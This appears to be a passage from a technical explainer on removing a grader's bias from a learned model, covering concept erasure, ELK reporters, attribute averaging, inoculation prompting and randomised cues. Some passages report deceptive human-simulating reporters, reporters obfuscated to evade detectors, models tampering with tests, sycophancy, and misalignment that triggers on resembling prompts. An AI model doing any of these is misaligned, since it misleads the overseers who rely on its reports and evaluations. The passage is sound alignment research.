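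Even better erasers can't avoid losing useful information that overlaps with the erased concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a simulation in which one useful variable was gradually made more dependent on the concept being erased. The concept stayed undetectable throughout and the unrelated variables survived almost perfectly, but the dependent variable became harder and harder to recover. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that perfect erasure may remove other information, and that earlier general methods couldn't guarantee either perfect erasure or the least possible loss.

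He and colleagues' proof also covers perfect erasure. If badges are associated with correctness, and a representation is completely independent of the badge but still contains information about correctness, then anyone who knows whether the answer is right can learn something about the badge from the representation. So a stronger eraser that targets the whole dataset would still not meet the condition that matters for grading.

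*LEACE* conjectures that no one can generally protect an attribute from every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the data could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and an eraser couldn't find what to remove. Forum answers contain no encrypted attributes, but nobody can describe in detail the process that generates them.

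### Hiding what the human will believe

Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of the vault and the diamond, have proposed similar methods for an AI that knows more than its evaluators. The reporter, a model trained to answer questions about the diamond, could learn to be a direct translator, which reports what the AI knows, or a human simulator, which reports what the vault's owners would believe. Unlike a direct translator, a human simulator has to work out what the camera will show, so it would be harder for the reporter to predict the owners' beliefs if it couldn't tell what they would see.

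In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, ran a contest for solutions to the problem, receiving 197 proposals and awarding $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* groups the entries by strategy and describes a *counterexample* to each, meaning a plausible situation in which the method would still produce a dishonest reporter. The situation doesn't have to be likely, because the researchers want a method that works in the worst case.

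Some contestants proposed training a second model, the *reconstructor*, to work out what the camera shows from the same parts of the AI's internal state that the reporter uses. Training penalizes the reporter if the reconstructor succeeds. In the forum example, training would penalize a student if another model could recover the badge from the information the student uses.

The penalty fails when predicting the human's belief takes less information than finding out the truth. Christiano and colleagues had already described such a case. A robber tampers with the camera so that it will keep showing the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if he can do so unnoticed. Once he has tampered with the camera, it is already clear that the owners will think the diamond is safe, but the AI hasn't yet worked out whether he will take it. A reporter can answer "safe" at that point, using less of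 the AI's state than an honest reporter would need.

Developers could give the reporter a fixed part of the AI's state instead of letting it choose what to look at, but the AI may not store a given fact in any predictable place. They could also show many reporters different random parts, hoping that some parts contain enough information for honest answers but not for simulation. If simulation needs much less information than honest answering, though, nearly every part that allows an honest answer will also allow a simulated one.

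Another group of entries would first compress the AI's state into a short summary. The summary must contain enough to answer many questions about the room, but not enough for a reconstructor to work out what the camera shows. The hope is that this removes the details needed for simulation while keeping honest answers easy.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a compressor that contains a human simulator. It estimates how likely a person would think each possible set of answers is, then uses those probabilities to encode the answers as efficiently as possible. The resulting summary is very short and reveals only what follows from the answers, so it satisfies the reconstructor. It also copies the human's mistakes. An honest summary would be longer because it would include details about the room that mean nothing to the human.

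A small version of this problem appears on the forum. Suppose the developers compress each answer into a single yes-or-no value, chosen to best predict the grader's marks. At *r* = 0.95, "sounds expert" predicts the mark 72.5% of the time and "is right" predicts it 70% of the time, so the best one-bit summary is "sounds expert", the grader's bias. At *r* = 0.8, "sounds expert" predicts only 65% of the marks, and the best summary is correctness. Compression keeps what best predicts the labels, whether or not it is the truth. At *r* = 0.95, a badge predictor would catch the problem because the summary reveals the badge 95% of the time, but the compressor in the vault has no such giveaway.

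Such a compressor may not be possible in practice. The simplest version would have to list every possible state of the world. The researchers also acknowledge that compression makes a dishonest reporter's task harder, and they expect the best compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate humans in others.

**Mind-blindness.** Calvin McCarter's entry, which received an honorable mention, would train the reporter to contain nothing that helps predict people. A separate model learns to simulate the human's answers. A detector then tries to predict that model's activations from the reporter's activations, and training penalizes the reporter when the detector succeeds. McCarter argued that a simulator might be hidden in a reporter's weights but would be harder to hide while running on real inputs. He hadn't fully checked the idea against the known counterexamples.

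The Alignment Research Center objects to this family of proposals because any reporter has a more complicated, obfuscated version that gives the same answers but hides how it calculates them. Many cryptographers consider it plausible that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can use it for anything except running it, and the researchers say much simpler scrambling would defeat these detectors. If simulating a human is much simpler than translating honestly, even a scrambled simulator may be simpler than the honest reporter. Training that favors simple or fast models could then select the scrambled simulator, and the detector would find nothing.

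Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces scrambling of this kind. Elazar and Goldberg's experiment on tweets showed a mild form of the same weakness, in which their network learned to defeat the adversary it was trained against but a fresh predictor could still detect race. Forum developers can at least train fresh predictors, because they have a record of every badge. If the scrambling defeated those too, the developers would have to find the bias in the student's scores on answers they know to be right or wrong.

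## Showing the cue in training, or randomising it before grading

The forum's student relies on style only because the badge is missing from its inputs. Developers can therefore try showing the student the badge during training, so that it doesn't need proxies, and neutralising the badge when they deploy the student.

In the forum example, the regression that includes the badge gives 0.4 for being right, 0.5 for a badge and nothing for style. A student that sees the badge can learn these values. If the developers then enter the same badge status for every author, the badge no longer affects the ranking, and there is no bonus for sounding expert in its place.

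### Averaging over the badge

The economists Pope and Sydnor proposed a method like this in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a service. They considered cases where the rules forbid using race, gender or age, and people also object to variables that correlate with them, such as zip codes and credit scores. They say their method can eliminate proxy effects and still predict better than a model that drops all the contentious variables. They illustrated it with data from a US system for profiling unemployed workers.

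Lindholm and colleagues cite this work as a forerunner of their own insurance price, which they calculate in two steps. They first fit a model that uses everything, including the protected attribute. They then average its predictions over a fixed distribution of the attribute, *P**(*c*). For the forum, this gives

neutral score = Σ over *c* of E[*L* | *x*, *c*] × *P**(*c*)

This is the central formula for a student that can't see the cue, with one change. The weight on each value of the cue was P(*c* | *x*), which depends on the text, and is now the same for every answer. If the developers set the badge share at one half, the scores are

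- wrong answers: 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.30
- right answers: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.70

A student that can't see the badge learns these scores only when style reveals nothing about the badge (*r* = 0.5). The averaged student learns them at any *r* below 1, so getting better at inferring badges doesn't make it a worse judge. Using a different badge share would shift both scores equally and not change the ranking. With a pass-or-fail cut-off of 0.5, any share between 10% and 90% gives the right verdict on every answer.

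Averaging also keeps evidence that erasing the proxies would destroy. In the earlier case, where 60% of expert-sounding answers and 40% of plain ones are right, a student without the badge scored expert-sounding answers 0.38 higher than plain ones, but only 0.08 of that gap was deserved. Suppose the badge adds no information about correctness once the style is known. A student that sees the badge then assigns 0.08 to style and the rest to the badge, and averaging removes only the badge's part.

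The method works with any type of model, and developers don't have to measure the leak first. But they need to know the badge status of at least some authors. Lindholm and colleagues built a network for insurers that hold the protected attribute for only some of their customers. It reads only the permitted information and produces one price for each possible value of the attribute. During training, it also learns to predict the attribute where the records lack it. On synthetic data with complete records, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. With incomplete records, it did much better than a network trained only on the customers whose attribute was known.

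### Train, then mask

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, describe a simpler version, *train-then-mask*:

1. Train the most accurate classifier possible on all the features, including the sensitive one.
2. Set the sensitive feature to the same value for everyone.
3. Add a constant to every score, chosen to make the verdicts as accurate as possible on a separate set of examples.

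The forum shows why the third step matters. If the developers treat every author as having no badge, right answers score 0.45 and a cut-off of 0.5 fails all of them. If they treat every author as having one, wrong answers score 0.55 and all pass. The developers should use trusted labels to choose the constant, because using the grader's marks would make the cut-off reflect its leniency.

Ghili and colleagues judge a classifier by whether it ranks people within each group in the same order as an unrestricted classifier, which is given everyone's group. In the unrestricted ranking, neither of two people in the same group gains from membership, so a classifier that reverses their order is probably using some feature as a proxy for the group. They prove that train-then-mask never reverses the order when the classifier is *separable*, meaning that it combines all the other features into one number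 before bringing in the sensitive feature. A logistic regression is separable, but a neural network usually isn't.

They tested the method on three datasets, with a linear classifier and a neural network. The table shows the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Dataset, attribute and model | Trained on everything | Attribute omitted | Train-then-mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, sex, linear | 0.170 | 0.163 | 0.092 |
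| German credit, age, linear | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Compas reoffending, race, linear | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Adult income, sex, neural network | 0.173 | 0.167 | 0.101 |
| German credit, age, neural network | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Compas reoffending, race, neural network | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Masking did better than omission every time, though the difference was large only on the income data. Its accuracy was within a percentage point of omission's in five of the six comparisons and four points higher in the other. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since the groups also differ in their other features. The neural networks still reordered people within groups after masking, but less often than after omission. On the income data, for example, the share of reordered pairs was 5.8% with masking and 8.3% with omission. Language models, like these networks, aren't separable, so their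 developers should expect some proxy use to remain.

The method extends to several cues at once. When Ghili and colleagues masked both sex and race in the income data, the gap between men and women was 0.083, compared with 0.170 when they omitted both.

They also explain why they don't simply penalize unequal outcomes. In an invented example, a college admits three of four applicants from one group and two of four from another, but the applicant it rejects from the first group has a record identical to that of someone it admits from the second. Equalizing the rates would mean admitting fewer people from the first group, even though that group faces the discrimination.

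### When badge and style never vary separately

Averaging depends on the student having seen both kinds of author for each kind of answer. At *r* = 1, every expert-sounding answer comes from a badge-holder and every plain one from someone else. The student can learn from the marks that the two features together are worth 0.5, but every way of dividing that bonus between them fits equally well. A student that assigns all of it to the badge is unbiased after averaging. One that assigns all of it to style keeps a bonus of 0.5 for sounding expert, which outweighs the 0.4 for being right. A linear student with a penalty on large weights would split the bonus evenly if the two features had the same scale, and with only 0.25 for style the ranking would still be correct.

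Just below 1, the answers that separate the two effects exist but are rare. They are the expert-sounding answers by people without badges and the plain answers by badge-holders. The table shows roughly how many marks a linear student needs to estimate the style bonus to within ±0.10 (two standard errors).

| Accuracy *r* of inferring the badge from style | Mismatched answers per 1,000 | Marks needed |
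|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 240 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 370 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 1,240 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 6,000 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 59,000 |

The number of marks needed grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (4*r*(1 − *r*)). This assumes that the student already knows which features to look at, so a language model would need more. Showing the badge is still better than withholding it. At *r* = 0.99, a student that can't see the badge learns a bonus of 0.49 for style however many marks it gets, while a student that sees the badge can learn from 6,000 marks that style is worth about nothing.

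Average accuracy can hide this problem too. If only badge-holders ever write anything like certain answers, the model has to guess how the grader would have marked them without the badge. Lindholm and colleagues warn that their price doesn't correct errors from thin data of this kind. A stronger student probably recognises more such answers.

### Naming the bias in the training prompt

Developers can apply the averaging method directly to a language model. They add the author's badge status to each training prompt. When they use the model, they score each answer once with a badge and once without, and average the scores. Researchers have tested looser versions, which describe the bias or the evaluator in words.

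In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to the training prompts asking for the unwanted behavior, then remove it when they use the model. Two teams published the idea in the same month. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on solutions to maths problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts had no such instruction, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still in capitals.

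Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, since the model already speaks Spanish when asked to, and so training puts less pressure on it to change how it behaves in general. In line with this, only instructions that described the unwanted behavior worked. When they trained a model on insecure code, a prompt that only described the model as writing code for users didn't help, although its wording was very similar to one that did.

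Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, ran an experiment close to the badge problem. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance were always rated 3 or 4, and the rest were rated 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this pattern in the test data, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. Some training prompts included an instruction, for example that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Instructions that linked higher sentiment to food or shoe size worked much worse.

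The prompt in this experiment also listed each review's topics, so the model didn't have to work out which reviews mentioned ambiance. Wichers and colleagues left out the list in a variant with food as the misleading topic, and the method still beat every alternative they tried.

For the forum, the instruction might describe the grader as lenient towards authors with expert badges. Unlike showing the student the badge, this sentence is the same for every answer and doesn't reveal whether a particular author has one. To fit the marks, the student still has to infer the badge from style. Because every training example contains the instruction, the formula for the average label describes what the student learns to do when the instruction is present, but doesn't determine what it does without it. The method therefore depends on the student tying the habit to the instruction. Its advantage is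 that the developers don't need a record of anyone's badge.

They do need to know about the bias, and the wording of the instruction can matter a lot. Wichers and colleagues also trained a small model on maths conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with users who were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this, but it worked much less well when they changed "Behave" to "Respond". In two of their four settings, early tests suggested that the protection weakened with longer training. The restaurant model also relied more on ambiance when a later prompt told it to.

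A small experiment suggests that the method can work in reinforcement learning too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a task that two Qwen models could pass by tampering with the test. With a hint in the training prompt, the models exploited the loophole almost every time. Once the researchers removed the hint, the models almost stopped cheating.

A model can keep the habit even if it doesn't show it without the instruction. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested for this with other prompts in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset containing 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all with the same unusual formatting. When asked for their name in that format, models trained without inoculation said "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and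 set aside one in which it hadn't worked. The other nine almost never said "Hitler" without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. Many also did so when the instruction was "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

The results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left a habit that returned only with very similar wording. The source of the training data also mattered. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 given the training instruction gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. When it had written them itself, instructions that resembled or contradicted the original no longer triggered the behavior. Using self-written answers also helped a DeepSeek model but not a Qwen model.

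None of these experiments used a grader's cue. But if the pattern holds for such cues, a forum prompt that says "ignore the author's reputation" could bring back the preference for badge-holders, because the prompt resembles the training instruction. The developers should therefore repeat the reliance tests with prompts that mention badges, including ones that ask for fairness.

### Telling the student who graded each answer

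Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. When they use the model, they instead give it a description of a better evaluator that never appeared in training.

Their first experiment tested political bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote replies to 3,240 pairs of opposing political prompts in four styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on these replies in three ways: with no label, with a label that correctly named the style, and with shuffled labels to check whether the extra text helps by itself. For the test, they labeled the evaluator "UNBIASED", and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model treated both sides equally well on 1,350 new pairs.

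| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |
| Not trained on the biased replies | 82.0% |

The correct labels undid a little under half of the damage from the biased training. Developers who could avoid the biased data would do better to skip this training, although the model without it refused more often. Harris and colleagues treat the result as only a rough indication, because the model that judged the replies is closely related to the one that wrote the training data.

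In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B checked a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for accepting it. During training, *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the label showed it as a "suggestibility level" from 33% to 100%. For the test, the researchers set the label to 0%. The model trained with labels accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.4% for the untrained model.

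The average of 21.6% includes three failed runs, out of nine, that kept the original model's habit of agreeing. If those three stayed near 48%, the other six averaged about 9%. The reward also penalised honesty less than a biased grader's marks would. Across all the values of *s*, accepting and rejecting a wrong answer earned the same on average, and in half of the examples honesty earned more. The model could tell from the labels which examples those were, so the 0% label continued a trend it had already seen in training.

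The "UNBIASED" label had no such trend to continue, since each training label named a political leaning. Lindholm and colleagues' method doesn't allow new labels of this kind, because its fixed distribution can only include values of the attribute that occur in the data. A language model can respond to the new label because it learned what "unbiased" means before this training, but the marks don't measure whether it applies the word as the developers intend.

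Harris and colleagues note that the labels may describe the evaluators wrongly, but they think it is easier to describe feedback accurately than to give accurate feedback. They also note that the model may learn what each label means in practice and ignore a label for an evaluator that doesn't exist. They expect the model to take such labels somewhat seriously, but they aren't sure. The forum's developers could reduce this risk by including their trusted labels in training, each marked as coming from someone who ran the code. The model would then have seen some real examples with that description before the developers use it later.

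### Changing what the grader sees

All of these methods leave the grader's marks unchanged. If the developers can collect new marks, they can deal with the badge before grading, either by hiding it from the grader as well or by assigning it at random.

Randomising the badge means flipping a coin for each answer and showing the grader a badge if it lands heads, whoever wrote the answer. The student still sees only the text. No feature of the text can predict a coin flip, so P(*c* | *x*), the probability of a badge given the text, is one half for every answer, however capable the student. The grader still favours badges, but an answer's style no longer has any bearing on whether it gets one. The grader's mistakes become the random noise that withholding the badge from the student was supposed to produce.

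Lindholm and colleagues replace P(*c* | *x*) with a fixed share in their calculation. The coin does the same in the data, so it works even at *r* = 1. The coin has to have the same odds for every answer. If the developers showed badges more often on one subject, the badges would be predictable from the subject.

The table compares three ways of presenting the same answers to the forum's grader, when the student infers the real badge from style 95% of the time. The last row assumes that a grader who sees no badges treats everyone as a newcomer.

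| What the grader sees | Grader's accuracy | Student's score for wrong, expert-sounding answers | Student's score for right, plain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's real badge status | 70% | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| A random badge | 70% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| No badges | 70% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The grader is right equally often in all three cases, so checking its accuracy wouldn't show any difference. With random badges, a student that passes everything above 0.5 judges every answer correctly. Without badges, the student ranks the answers correctly, but it needs a lower cut-off to pass any of them.

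Hiding the badge from the grader can fail if the grader guesses it, as employers apparently guessed at criminal records after "ban the box" laws. A grader who assumes that every expert-sounding answer comes from a badge-holder would give the whole 0.5 bonus to style, which the student can see directly. That is worse than the 0.45 the student learned from the real badges. A random badge may discourage guessing because the grader seems to know already who holds a badge, but the grader may stop believing badges after seeing several on clumsy answers.

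Showing human graders false badges also deceives them, so developers might want to disclose the practice, at least in general terms. If the grader is a model, developers can have it grade every answer once with a badge and once without, then average the two grades, instead of assigning badges at random.

Randomising also removes any information the badge gave the grader about whether an answer was right. In the earlier case, badge-holders write 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and the grader is right 80% of the time with real badges but only 70% with random ones. If badge-holders have no distinctive style, hiding the badge only from the student already preserves the ranking, so randomising makes the marks noisier for no benefit.

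### Cues inside the answer

Neither change works for a cue that is part of the answer itself, such as a confident tone. Developers could have a language model rewrite each answer in a randomly chosen tone before the grader sees it, and train the student on the original. The tone the grader reacts to would then be unrelated to the tone the student reads. As with neutral rewriting of the student's inputs, the rewrite may change what the answer gets right or wrong.

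Developers can't randomise a question's subject, but they can choose who grades it. If graders pick their own questions, the lenient ones may cluster on certain subjects, and the student can learn from the subject how leniently to score. Assigning graders at random removes this link between subject and leniency. It doesn't help when none of the graders understands a subject. In that case the developers need a grader who does, or a way to run the code.

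### What each method requires

| Method | What developers must know | What they must record | What they must control | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the cue from the student | The cue | Nothing | The student's inputs | Proxies in the text |
| Show the cue, then average over it | The cue | The cue for all or some of the marked answers | The cue's value in use | Text that always reveals the cue |
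| Inoculation prompt | The bias, well enough to describe it | Nothing | The prompts in training and in use | Later prompts that resemble the instruction |
| Evaluator label | How each mark came about | The evaluator for each mark | The label in use | A label the model misreads or disregards |
| Hide the cue from the grader | The cue | Nothing | What the grader sees | Guesses by the grader |
| Randomise the cue for the grader | The cue | Nothing | What the grader sees | Cues inside the answer |

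Developers with a large archive of old marks can't randomise what those graders saw, but they can collect a small batch of new marks with random badges to add answers whose style doesn't match the badge, which are rare in the archive. Suppose they have 10,000 old marks and style reveals the badge 99% of the time, so only about 100 answers are mismatched. If they collect 1,000 new marks with random badges, about 500 will be mismatched, as many as they would get from about 50,000 more ordinary marks. They can then train a student on both sets, show it whichever badge the grader saw, and average over the badge when they use it. To do this, they have to record the badge randomly assigned to each new answer.
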